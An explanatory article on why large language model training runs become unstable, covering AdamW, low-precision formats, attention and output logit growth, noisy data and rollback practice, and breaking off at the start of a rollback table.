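# Why large AI models are hard to train robustly, and what goes wrong before release

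## What happens when a large model is trained, and what would make the result robust?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. The network is one long formula containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers choose the data, the layout of the network and a rule for changing the parameters, but they don't set the parameters by hand. A cluster of processors applies the rule several hundred thousand times, and each time the probabilities should fit the training text slightly better.

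Most developers keep the details of this process private, so the running example here is a university project. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team published its training logs and checkpoints (saved copies of the training state) along with the finished models. The largest of the six has about 375 billion parameters.

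### One update

Each update of the 375B model begins with a batch of 4,096 passages of 8,192 tokens, about 34 million tokens together. At every position in every passage the network outputs a raw score, or logit, for each of the 250,624 tokens in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The loss, the number that training tries to lower, is the average cross-entropy over the $n$ predictions in the batch:

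$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A token that the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. A network that spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary would have a loss of about 12.4. Near the end of its first phase of training, the 375B model's loss averaged 0.88, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.41 on the token that came next.

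Next the processors work backwards through the network to compute the gradient, which lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. The gradient norm is the gradient's overall size. The K2 Team cap this norm at 1.0 by shrinking any larger gradient to that size before using it.

The simplest rule would now subtract a fixed multiple of the gradient from the parameters. Most large runs use AdamW instead, a method that Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, derived from an earlier one called Adam. It keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient $g$ and one of its square:

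$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t$$

$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

Both start at zero and are therefore too small at first, so the algorithm corrects them, with $\hat m_t = m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)$ and $\hat v_t = v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)$. The parameter $\theta$ then moves as follows, in the form that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} - \eta\lambda\,\theta_{t-1}$$

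$\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If recent gradients are similar, the fraction is close to 1 or −1 and the parameter moves by about $\eta$. If they keep changing sign, the fraction is near zero and the parameter hardly moves. The last term, weight decay, shrinks every parameter towards zero, by about one part in 98,000 per step with the K2 Team's settings ($\eta = 1.4 \times 10^{-4}$, $\lambda = 0.073$). The older practice was to add a penalty on large parameters to the loss, but Loshchilov and Hutter showed that Adam's division by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ then weakens the penalty on parameters with large gradients.

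That division is also a weak point, because $v$ lags when gradients suddenly grow. Suppose one gradient is much larger than all those before it. With the K2 Team's values, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the fraction is about 0.45, which gives a moderate step. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the default in Loshchilov and Hutter's algorithm, it is about 3.2, so the parameter moves about three times as far as it would under steady gradients.

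AdamW is no longer the only optimiser used to train large models. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), reports using a newer method called Muon for most of its network, and AdamW for the input embeddings, the output layer and the normalisation weights. Muon treats each matrix of parameters as a whole and evens out the size of the update across its directions. DeepSeek chose it partly for stability, but the evidence that it is more stable is mixed. In *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of training the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, Muon beat AdamW when well tuned but was more prone to divergence, a rise in the loss from which the run does not recover. The team suspected that a software bug might have caused some of the failures.

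Every method needs a schedule for the learning rate. In a phase called warmup, engineers start the rate near zero and raise it over a few thousand steps, because early gradients are erratic and the running averages rest on very few batches. Later they lower the rate so that the parameters can settle. DeepSeek warmed up over 2,000 steps, held the rate constant for most of the run and lowered it to a tenth of that value near the end. The K2 Team warmed up over 4,500 steps and did not lower the rate during pre-training. Instead, they averaged the last few checkpoints, which has a similar effect, and lowered the rate in the next stage.

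A peak learning rate that is too high or too low can hurt training, but a range of values in between can work about equally well. Hugging Face trained the same 1-billion-parameter model at four learning rates. At 0.05, the loss shot up almost immediately and never recovered. At 0.0001, the model learned much more slowly than the others. The two rates in between, 0.0005 and 0.005, gave comparable results despite the tenfold difference.

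### Where in the network trouble starts

The network that produces the logits is a transformer. In the 375B model it has 61 layers. Each token is represented as a list of 6,144 numbers, and every layer adds something to those numbers. Four parts of this design matter for the failures described in later sections.

Attention lets a token draw on earlier ones. The layer computes query, key and value vectors from each token. It multiplies a token's query by the keys of earlier tokens, and a softmax turns the products into weights on those tokens' values. Nothing in the formula limits the products. If they grow very large, the softmax puts nearly all its weight on a single token, and almost no gradient flows back through it to correct this. Normalising queries and keys before multiplying them, known as QK-norm, prevents the products from growing so large. DeepSeek's engineers normalise queries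 and the shared key-value vectors and report that this effectively stops the growth.

Normalisation layers do the same job for the main list of numbers. The usual version, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so a typical entry has a size of about 1. A single entry can still reach the square root of the width, about 78 in the 375B model. The K2 Team regard this as a risk in wide networks, and in four of their smaller models they normalised the vector in separate groups, which lowers the maximum. They credit the change with a substantial gain in stability, although one of the four, the 7B, still needed 43 rollbacks (returns to a checkpoint earlier than the latest one).

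The output layer produces the logits, which are converted into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so the loss by itself doesn't determine the logits' overall level, and they can drift. Some teams add a small penalty, called the z-loss, to limit this drift.

Finally, many large models are mixtures of experts (MoE). Most layers of the 375B model contain 192 sub-networks, or experts, and a router sends each token to eight of them, plus one that processes every token. Only about 24 billion parameters are used for each token, so the model takes far less compute to train than its size suggests. But the router either selects an expert or doesn't, so a tiny change in its scores can send a token to a different expert with a quite different output. When loss spikes (sudden jumps of the loss above its recent level) occurred in DeepSeek's training,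 the engineers traced them to extreme values in the MoE layers and found that routing seemed to make these values worse.

### Fewer bits, faster arithmetic

Every number used in training takes up memory and has to move between chips, so engineers store as many as they can in formats that use fewer bits. A floating-point number has a sign bit, exponent bits that set its range, and mantissa bits that set its precision.

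| Format | Exponent / mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next number up |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 / 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| BF16 | 8 / 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 / 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 / 3 | 448 | 0.125 |

BF16 has the range of FP32 at half the size, but it is less precise. Near 0.1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0005 apart, so adding an update of 0.00014 to a parameter of 0.1 leaves it unchanged after rounding. The K2 Team therefore keep a master copy of the parameters in FP32 and add up gradients in FP32, while most of the arithmetic runs in BF16. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) describes this sort of mixed precision as close to universal in pre-training, but adds that BF16 runs can still become unstable.

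FP8 shortens numbers further, to eight bits each. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) proposed the two variants in the table, E4M3 for parameters and activations (the intermediate values that the layers compute) and E5M2 for gradients. Their range is so narrow that software must first rescale each block of numbers so that its largest entry just fits within the maximum. One extreme value can then leave the rest of the block with little precision. If it is 100,000 times the typical entry and is scaled to 448, the E4M3 maximum, the typical entry becomes about 0.0045, where E4M3 numbers are 0.002 apart.

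The speedup from FP8 depends on the set-up. Micikevicius and colleagues found almost no loss of quality in models of up to 175 billion parameters, but they simulated FP8 on 16-bit hardware and so could not measure speed. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports training times 7% to 22% shorter than with BF16 for models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a model for mathematics and search, estimates a 1.5-fold speedup and calls suppressing extreme activations crucial to keeping its FP8 run stable.

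### From pre-training to reinforcement learning

Pre-training takes most of the compute. The 375B model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, much of it generated by other models. The run had two phases, of 210,000 and 240,000 steps. Between the phases, the K2 Team changed the data mixture, kept the parameters, discarded AdamW's running averages and warmed up the learning rate again over 1,000 steps.

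Mid-training continues next-token prediction on more carefully chosen data. Here it used about 1.9 trillion tokens in four stages, while the length of text the model could handle at once rose from 8,192 to 512k tokens. The data shifted towards long documents, reasoning and records of software agents at work.

In post-training, the aim changes from predicting text to doing tasks. The K2 Team trained five specialists from the same checkpoint, for search, office-type knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. Each learned by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the update makes the better-than-average attempts more likely. The team then merged the five sets of parameters into one and finished with supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token prediction on worked demonstrations.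 All this took 13.3 days. Other developers arrange the stage differently. DeepSeek, for example, also trains specialists but has a single model learn from their outputs instead of merging parameters. Reinforcement learning differs importantly from the earlier stages because its training data come from the model itself and change as the model changes.

### What "robust" can mean

People use the word for at least three different things, and a developer can have any one of them without the others.

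A training run is robust if it finishes without the loss diverging and the machines compute what the engineers intended. A finished model is robust if it still performs well on inputs unlike its training data, a difference known as distribution shift. For instance, after merging their specialists, the K2 Team found that the model had trouble with unfamiliar formats of agent harness, the software and prompts through which a model uses tools, so they used the last round of fine-tuning to address this. A test result is robust if the ability it measures carries over to real use. Scores can change for reasons unrelated to ability, such as details of the test's implementation, so the K2 Team ran their own models and their competitors' through the same harness.

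The loss curve, which engineers watch most closely, mainly reflects how the training run is going rather than the quality of the resulting model. It is an average over the training data, so it doesn't measure how the model handles inputs missing from that data. It can even miss large changes on ordinary tests. During mid-training of K2-Horizon's 3.7B model, scores at one checkpoint fell by about 28 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and by about 15 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with no spike in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint tested, and nobody has explained the dip. A rough run can also produce a strong model. The 375B model had the roughest pre-training of the family for its length, with 40 rollbacks, but in its developers' own tests it came first or second among five open models on most agent and coding benchmarks.

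### Why the final run is different

A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. Counting only active parameters, pre-training the 375B model would take about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 8,000 times as many as one run in Hugging Face's comparison of learning rates. A team can do four small runs to find out that one setting diverges, but Hugging Face's engineers say they cannot repeat a run of several weeks just to try out learning rates. The K2 Team likewise fixed its key settings in advance from small experiments.

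Problems that the small experiments missed therefore appear during the full training run, often after weeks of computing. Engineers can start again, but they lose the training already done, as Hugging Face did when it restarted SmolLM3 after a trillion tokens, out of an eventual 11 trillion. More often, they fix the run in progress. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, or 8 billion tokens, so that they could go back without losing much work. DeepSeek's engineers found that going back only postponed the next spike, but two changes to the training procedure kept the run stable. They published both changes and said they do not fully understand why either works.

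## Why does the loss of a large training run suddenly jump?

Researchers have proposed several causes for these jumps and have deliberately reproduced most of them in small models. Identifying which one caused a jump in a particular large run is much harder, because several can act at once and teams can rarely afford to repeat such a run.

Engineers use the word "spike" for two different events. In a fast spike, the loss rises sharply within a few steps and usually comes back down. In a slow divergence, it rises gradually over thousands of steps and never recovers. The two may have largely different explanations, and many experiments cover only one of them.

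### Steps too large for the curvature

Take a single parameter $w$ with loss $\frac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$. The minimum is at zero, and the curvature $\lambda$ sets how steeply the sides rise. The gradient is $\lambda w$, so a plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\lambda w_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t$$

With $\lambda = 25$ and $\eta = 0.1$, each update multiplies $w$ by −1.5. Starting from 1, $w$ goes to −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.4, while the loss climbs from 12.5 to 28, 63 and 142. Each step heads towards the minimum but overshoots and lands further away on the other side. At $\eta = 0.07$ the multiplier is −0.75, so $w$ shrinks towards 0. The updates diverge when $\eta\lambda$ is greater than 2, which here means a learning rate above 0.08.

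A network's loss has a different curvature in every direction, and all of these curvatures change during training. Training usually continues even after the largest one passes the threshold of $2/\eta$. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) recounts a 2021 finding by Cohen and colleagues that when every step uses the whole dataset, the largest curvature rises to about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there, while the loss keeps falling unevenly. Farid, who works at the company Leo AI, saw the same in a one-block transformer trained at 56 learning rates with three random seeds. In the 144 runs that did not diverge, the largest curvature ended 0 to 21% above the threshold. Outcomes were erratic near the upper limit of the learning rate. With one seed, training diverged at a learning rate of 1.68 but not at 2.47.

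A model with two parameters shows how a run can cross the threshold and recover. Let the loss be $(w_1w_2-1)^2/2$. It is zero wherever the product is 1, so the minima form a curved valley. The curvature across this valley is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which equals 2 at the point (1, 1) and is larger further out. With $\eta = 0.95$, the threshold is about 2.1. A run starting at (1.6, 0.4), where $w_1^2+w_2^2$ is 2.72, has an initial loss of 0.065. The loss rises to 0.21 and then 0.64 in the first two steps, then falls to 0.013 in the third. The overshooting has moved the parameters along the valley to where the curvature is lower. In Farid's run of this model, they settled where the curvature is 2.01, just under the threshold.

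On a loss curve, this would appear as a tenfold spike followed by a recovery without intervention. Lewkowycz and colleagues, who introduced the model in 2020, called this behavior a catapult. Above a second, higher learning-rate threshold, the parameters diverge. Farid lists whether the spikes in large runs are catapults as an open problem. The model offers an appealing explanation for fast spikes, but it doesn't include random batches or AdamW.

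### A running average that lags

AdamW complicates the threshold because it divides each parameter's step by $\sqrt{\hat v}$, where $\hat v$ is a running average of squared gradients. Stability then depends roughly on the curvature relative to $\sqrt{\hat v}$, up to a constant that depends on the momentum. A direction can become unstable even if its curvature hasn't changed, because $\hat v$ shrinks when its gradients stay small for a while.

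The lag in $v$ then makes things worse. One outlying gradient causes more than one oversized step, because it stays in the average $m$ and keeps the parameter moving the same way for a couple of dozen steps. If the later gradients are negligible beside the outlier, the parameter moves about 32 learning rates in total with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, ten times the first step. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the total is about 6 learning rates.

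Capping the gradient norm offers limited protection against these jumps. The cap applies to the gradient as a whole, whereas AdamW scales each parameter's update according to that parameter's own gradient history. If a group of parameters has tiny gradients, those gradients can grow a hundredfold while the overall norm barely changes.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAM*, looked for such outliers in the gradients of models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. During the first 1,000 steps, they found many gradients more than 50 times their average size, and some about 1,000 times. The outliers coincided with small bumps in the loss, none of which led to divergence. In a 60-million-parameter model, setting the outlying gradients to zero improved the final result, so the outliers had been harming training.

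Part of that harm comes later. Huang and colleagues simulated a stream of ordinary gradients with a single large one at step 30. The average $m$ recovered in about 50 steps, but $v$ was still too high more than 200 steps later, and while $v$ is too high the parameter moves too little. An outlier's contribution to $v$ takes 693 steps to halve with $\beta_2 = 0.999$, but only 14 with 0.95, the value in the K2 Team's runs. To reduce the harm, Huang and colleagues reset both averages at regular intervals and shrank any single gradient far above its own past values.

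All this shows what an outlier does after it appears. It is less certain whether the lag also triggers the large spikes, because these experiments did not vary the lag to see whether spikes followed, but the arithmetic makes it plausible.

### Attention logits that grow

The best-tested explanations concern particular places in the network. In attention, the logit between tokens $i$ and $j$ is

$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

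where $q_i$ is a query, $k_j$ a key and $d_h$ the number of entries in each. The layer makes queries and keys with two separate matrices of parameters. If both matrices double in size, the logits quadruple. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, suspect that this quadratic growth is the root of the trouble. They found that the logits grew because queries and keys became longer, and not because they pointed more nearly the same way.

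Large attention logits are hard to undo. When attention is split between two tokens and one receives the weight $p$, a small change in the logits changes that weight in proportion to $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 when the weights are equal but about 0.000045 when the logits differ by 10, so the gradient that could correct a bad choice is about 5,500 times weaker. Dehghani and colleagues ran into this problem in 2023 while training a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters.

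They addressed it with QK-norm, which gives the entries of every query and key a root mean square of 1. Each vector then has length $\sqrt{d_h}$, so the dot product of two such vectors cannot exceed $d_h$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$ limits each logit to at most $\sqrt{d_h}$, which is about 11 for vectors of 128 entries. Many versions include learned multipliers, which can raise this limit. The parameter matrices can still grow, but their size no longer affects the logits.

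To test QK-norm, Wortsman and colleagues trained models of various sizes at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Without it, larger models diverged at lower learning rates, but with it, even a model of 1.2 billion parameters trained to a low loss at 0.3. Larger models were still more sensitive to the learning rate, so QK-norm removes only one of the causes of failure.

### Output logits that drift

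The output layer has a different problem, which begins with a neat property of the loss. Let $y_i$ be 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all others. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to logit $z_i$ is then $p_i - y_i$. The probabilities sum to one and so do the $y_i$, which means that

$$\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \sum_i p_i - \sum_i y_i = 1 - 1 = 0$$

The output layer stores a vector $e_i$ for each token and multiplies it by the network's final vector $h$ to get $z_i$. The gradient for $e_i$ is $(p_i - y_i)h$, so these gradients also sum to zero over the vocabulary. A plain gradient step therefore changes individual vectors but not their average.

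AdamW unbalances the logit gradients by dividing each one by $\sqrt{\hat v}$, a measure of its past size. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second token is the right one. The gradients are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1, which add up to zero. If the third token is rare, its past gradients have been small, and its $\sqrt{\hat v}$ might be a tenth of the others'. Dividing by 1, 1 and 0.1 gives 0.7, −0.8 and 1.0, which add up to 0.9. An update moves against the gradient, so the average logit falls a little. Token frequencies in real text differ enormously, and these small imbalances can add up over a long run. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, credit this account to earlier work by Felix and Tobias Stollenwerk.

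Wortsman and colleagues trained a model of only 2.4 million parameters at a learning rate of 0.1. Late in training, its output logits became very negative and the loss rose. The same happened at every model size they tried when they used neither weight decay nor the z-loss.

The z-loss adds a term to the training loss:

$$L_z = 10^{-4}\,(\log Z)^2, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every logit adds $c$ to $\log Z$, so the penalty is sensitive to the drift that doesn't affect the cross-entropy. If $\log Z$ fell to −300, the penalty would be 9, several times an ordinary loss. Its gradients over the vocabulary would sum to −0.06, rather than zero as with the cross-entropy, and this would push the logits back up. Google's PaLM team introduced the penalty in 2022, and it is still in use. Chen and colleagues report that tests for the latest recipe of the open Marin project went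 substantially worse without it.

Another method, μ-centering, reaches the same end more directly. After every update it subtracts the average output vector from each of the individual ones.

Adding the same amount to every logit changes none of the probabilities, so it doesn't change the gradients flowing back into the network either. In theory, the drift should therefore be harmless, and correcting it should make no difference.

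### Rounding

Chen and colleagues argue that rounding is the missing part of the explanation. In BF16, neighbouring numbers between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$ are $2^{e-7}$ apart, so those between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. If two tokens have logits 0 and 1, the second is 2.7 times as likely as the first. Adding 300 to both logits leaves the exact odds unchanged, but BF16 cannot represent 301 and rounds it to 300. The two tokens then have equal odds, and no later step in the calculation can recover the difference.

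To test the idea, Chen and colleagues trained small models with 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They ran unusually long experiments only at 28 and 404 million. The 404M models saw 96 billion tokens, about 12 times the amount usually considered optimal for a fixed compute budget. All of them had QK-norm, which ruled out attention logits as a cause of instability. At the higher learning rates, several runs looked healthy for most of training and then got steadily worse. Chen and colleagues call these late, unrecoverable failures time bombs.

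In the 28M models, they then changed only the precision of the output layer. "BF16 mixed" is the usual arrangement, which keeps an FP32 master copy of the parameters. "BF16 only" also stores the layer's parameters and AdamW's averages in BF16. The table shows how many of five runs failed at each peak learning rate. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

| Output layer | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
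|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | – | – | – | – | 0 of 5 |
| BF16 mixed | – | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| BF16 only | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The FP32 result is the most informative because the logits grew in those runs too, but without visibly disrupting training. In the BF16 runs, the rounding error rose by orders of magnitude before each failure.

Replacing AdamW in the output layer with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum largely stops the drift. SGD with momentum follows a running average of the gradients without dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v}$, so the updates keep their zero sum. The z-loss and μ-centering also prevented the time bombs in the 28M models and kept the rounding error low. Computing the output layer in FP32 also works but is slow, because this layer requires one of the largest multiplications in the model.

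SGD has an advantage mainly at extreme settings. In shorter runs of a 404M model, z-loss did slightly better at a learning rate of 0.1, with a final loss of 3.16 against 3.19 for SGD. At 0.3, SGD reached 3.17, while the loss had risen to 6.6 with z-loss and 28 with plain AdamW. SGD also needs its own learning rate and a momentum of 0.99 to keep up, because AdamW's division helps the model learn rare tokens. With the output layer entirely in BF16, SGD finished noticeably behind the other remedies.

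One of their control experiments fits the explanation less well. They corrected the loss calculation to avoid certain rounding errors in the gradient, but did not correct rounding in the logits. With the output layer entirely in BF16, all five runs still failed, but later. In the usual mixed arrangement, none of the five failed before training ended, even though the logits and their rounding error kept growing. Rounding in the gradient may therefore contribute to the failures. Attention has a similar weakness. *Broken symmetry in bf16 attention* (2026), which Chen and colleagues cite as concurrent work, traces late instability to BF16 rounding as gradients pass back through attention.

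Shorter number formats can also make training unstable. In *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, Su, Kwun and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 1,000 language models in formats where each block of 32 numbers shares one scale factor, which newer Nvidia chips support. Training was prone to sharp, random instabilities, particularly in the runs with the most compute. Team members Anand and Su (2025) wrote in a summary for Harvard's Kempner Institute that every combination of formats eventually became unstable. In nearly all the models, the gradient norm grew out of control before the loss jumped.

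They traced part of this to the normalisation layers, whose learned multipliers cluster around 1. Each block's shared scale has to be a power of two, so it can't always fit the block exactly. Suppose the largest multiplier in a block is 0.99. The rule picks a scale of 1/512, and dividing by it turns multipliers of 0.93, 0.96 and 0.99 into 476, 492 and 507. The largest value the 8-bit format E4M3 can hold is 448, so all three become 448, which scales back to 0.875. The three multipliers are now identical and too small, and such errors bias the gradient at every step.

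The overflow doesn't fully explain the failures either. Anand and Su raised the shared scale by one power of two, which should prevent the overflow, but this had no large effect on stability. Leaving the multipliers out of the 8-bit format delayed the failures considerably but did not stop them.

A much simpler network, one without attention, reliably broke down around step 5,100. Switching everything to FP32 at step 4,500 saved the run, but the same switch at step 5,080 only postponed the failure. By then the fault was already in the parameters and running averages, and higher precision could not remove it.

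In the language models, combining 8-bit parameters with BF16 activations came close to the results of full BF16 training. So did using the low-precision format only on the forward pass and computing gradients in higher precision. Other teams have also completed FP8 runs, so the study is evidence against particular ways of using eight bits more than against eight bits in general. Its largest models used about 1/40,000 of the compute used to pre-train the 375B K2-Horizon model, but the problem got worse with size within the study, so it would be rash to assume that it fades in larger models.

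### Is the data to blame?

When the loss jumps, it is natural to suspect the batch the model just processed, because web text contains long runs of identifiers, broken markup and other junk. A common response is to restart from a slightly earlier checkpoint and skip the data around the spike.

A batch of training data causes a spike in the loss only when the model is in a vulnerable state. Chen and colleagues report that in 2022 the PaLM team replayed the batches from around a spike, starting from different checkpoints, and the spike did not come back. If the batches were harmful in themselves, they would have caused spikes from those checkpoints too.

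Chen and colleagues looked more closely at fast spikes, which they produced in models with 162 million parameters or more. During a spike, a few tokens accounted for most of the rise in loss. The worst case they found was in a normal sentence about a war commemoration, where the correct token after "Command" was "ery", forming "Commandery". The model gave nearly all the probability to the unrelated fragment "ible", so the loss on that single token was 610. When they replaced "Command" with a comma and kept the same target, the loss dropped to 12.7.

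They then skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations above the recent average and restored AdamW's earlier state, but more spikes followed. Ignoring the worst 0.2% of tokens suppressed the spikes but made the model learn less well overall. The fix that worked was adding learned multipliers to the models' normalisation layers, which had none. Chen and colleagues trained five pairs of models, using the same seed and data within each pair, and the fast spikes largely disappeared in the versions with the multipliers.

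Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) showed in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* that sufficiently bad data can make a training run diverge. They mixed random tokens into clean text and trained models of about 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, with 20 random seeds for each setting. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed at least 0.5 above its previous best for 600 steps. None of the 20 runs at each size diverged on the clean text. With noise, some did, and the share rose with the amount of noise and the size of the model.

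Drawing the random tokens from a set of five made training diverge far more often than drawing them from the whole vocabulary of 200,000, which may be why an earlier study that used the whole vocabulary reported no divergence. The choice of those five tokens made almost no difference, whether they were very common or never occurred in the clean text. Inserting noise between real tokens did more damage than overwriting them. Deeper models were more fragile, while width had little effect. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 3 of 20 runs when only 5% of its tokens were noise.

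Chance still decided which runs failed. In one example, four runs had the same 1.3-billion-parameter design and 15% noise but different random seeds, and only two diverged. This is more consistent with PaLM's replay than it first appears. Noise raises the odds of failure over a whole run, but engineers can't necessarily trace a failure to one batch and remove it. Cleaning the corpus beforehand is therefore more likely to help than skipping batches afterwards. Huang and colleagues' results also support cleaning, since outlying gradients were rarer, though still present, on a cleaner dataset.

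Zhang and colleagues also offer a way to tell bad data from an excessive learning rate. By step 1,000, the highest attention logit had passed about 4,000 in the settings where a high learning rate caused divergence, compared with only about 1,800 for noisy data. The parameters were also smaller with noisy data. Their models had no QK-norm, which normally keeps attention logits far below either figure, so engineers whose models use it would need some other sign.

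### What small models can show about large ones

Almost all of this evidence comes from small models trained at deliberately high learning rates. Wortsman and colleagues supported this method by showing that two problems first noticed in very large models, attention-logit growth and output-logit drift, also appear in small models when the learning rate is high enough. QK-norm and the z-loss fixed these problems in the small models too.

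Wortsman and colleagues also used the small models to predict instability in a larger one. By extending the trend of the attention logits across model sizes, they predicted that the larger model would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, and confirmed this by training it. With the same approach, they found a less familiar problem, which is that gradients shrink as models grow, until the tiny constant $\epsilon$ in the denominator of AdamW's update is no longer negligible and the updates become too small.

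This makes a good case for the two logit problems, but it doesn't extend to every spike. Wortsman and colleagues say they studied slow divergence, not loss spikes. Short runs can also miss problems that develop slowly. In Chen and colleagues' 28M models, severe late logit growth appeared only when training went on long enough. The learning rates were also much higher than normal. In the usual mixed precision, time bombs began to appear at a learning rate of 0.03, about 200 times the peak rate of the 375B K2-Horizon model. Large networks become unstable at lower learning rates than small ones, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but Chen and colleagues caution that their findings may not fully carry over to spikes that arise naturally in larger models.

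Wortsman's and Chen's models also sent every token through the same parameters, whereas many current large models are mixtures of experts. Zhang and colleagues tested small mixtures with 16 experts and found them about as sensitive to noisy data as ordinary models. But a model without a router cannot reproduce the kind of spike that DeepSeek's engineers traced to their expert layers.

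## What do teams do when a run becomes unstable, and does it work?

Teams usually respond first by going back to a saved checkpoint and trying again. This often gets a run past an isolated spike, but it fails when the fault is already in the checkpoint. Engineers then have to go further back, or change the model or the way they train it. The K2 Team, the open Marin project and DeepSeek have all done this and published enough detail to compare the results.

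Restarting an unstable run became a known practice through two runs in 2022. When the loss of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM spiked, engineers restarted from about 100 steps earlier and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023), which describes this procedure, reports dozens of spikes, while *COPUS* (2026), a paper on changing the batch size during training, reports roughly 20. The engineers training Meta's OPT-175B lowered the learning rate before restarting.

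Lowering the learning rate helps, but it can make the model worse. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes a chemistry model, MIST, whose loss sometimes jumped and never came back down. Increasing weight decay only delayed the jumps. A much lower learning rate prevented them, but training was slower and ended at a higher loss.

### Which spikes need a response?

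Many loss spikes pass without intervention, and some have a known, harmless cause. In the *COPUS* runs, the loss often jumped when the batch size increased, because the learning rate rose with it while AdamW's average of squared gradients still reflected the earlier batches. The loss recovered within a few steps each time.

*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), an account of the 300-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model Ling, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little damage, from wide ones, which can lower benchmark scores to nearly the level of random guessing.

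To count spikes consistently, the K2 Team compare each loss with its recent past:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t}$$

Here $y_t$ is the loss at step $t$, and $m_t$ is the median loss over a trailing window covering 1% of the run. $\mathrm{MAD}_t$ is the median distance between the losses in that window and their rolling median. The factor 1.4826 makes $z$ comparable to a number of standard deviations. Medians work well here because a few earlier spikes barely change them. A spike begins when $z$ exceeds 5 and ends once $z$ has stayed below 2 for three steps.

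In one brief spike, the 375B model's loss reached 1.07 against a normal level of 0.89, which gave a $z$ score of about 15. One unit of $z$ was therefore a loss increase of about 0.012, and a loss of 0.95 would already have counted as a spike. The test is sensitive, and most of the spikes it detects need no response.

While the model was training, the team used a cruder check. Every 30 minutes, a program examined the recent losses. If ten steps in a row had a loss above 0.97, and at least one was above 1.2, it restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the spike. Half of the spikes that remained in the first phase's final history lasted four steps or fewer, too short to trigger a restart. Fixed thresholds may also need adjusting when the data changes. In the second phase, which used different data, the loss still averaged 0.98 at the end, so ordinary steps would have exceeded the lower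 threshold and engineers would have had to raise it.

A warning before the loss jumps would be more useful, and the gradient norm is the natural place to look for one. The K2 Team estimated that each standard deviation of increase in the logarithm of the norm over the preceding ten steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in the first phase and 1.8 in the second. The norm 11 to 100 steps earlier had no measurable effect. Spikes began on fewer than one step in 700, so a spike is still unlikely even when its odds double. The team also suspect that the rise just before a spike is the beginning of the spike itself.

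### Forty rollbacks

The K2 Team count a return to the latest checkpoint as a restart, not a rollback. Their logs include the discarded attempts as well as the steps that led to the final model. This table, from *K2-Horizon*, covers pre-training for all six models. The rollback rates are calculated from its counts.

| Run | Spikes kept in the final history | Spikes on discarded attempts | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps | Deepest rollback (steps) |
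|---|---|---|---|---|---|
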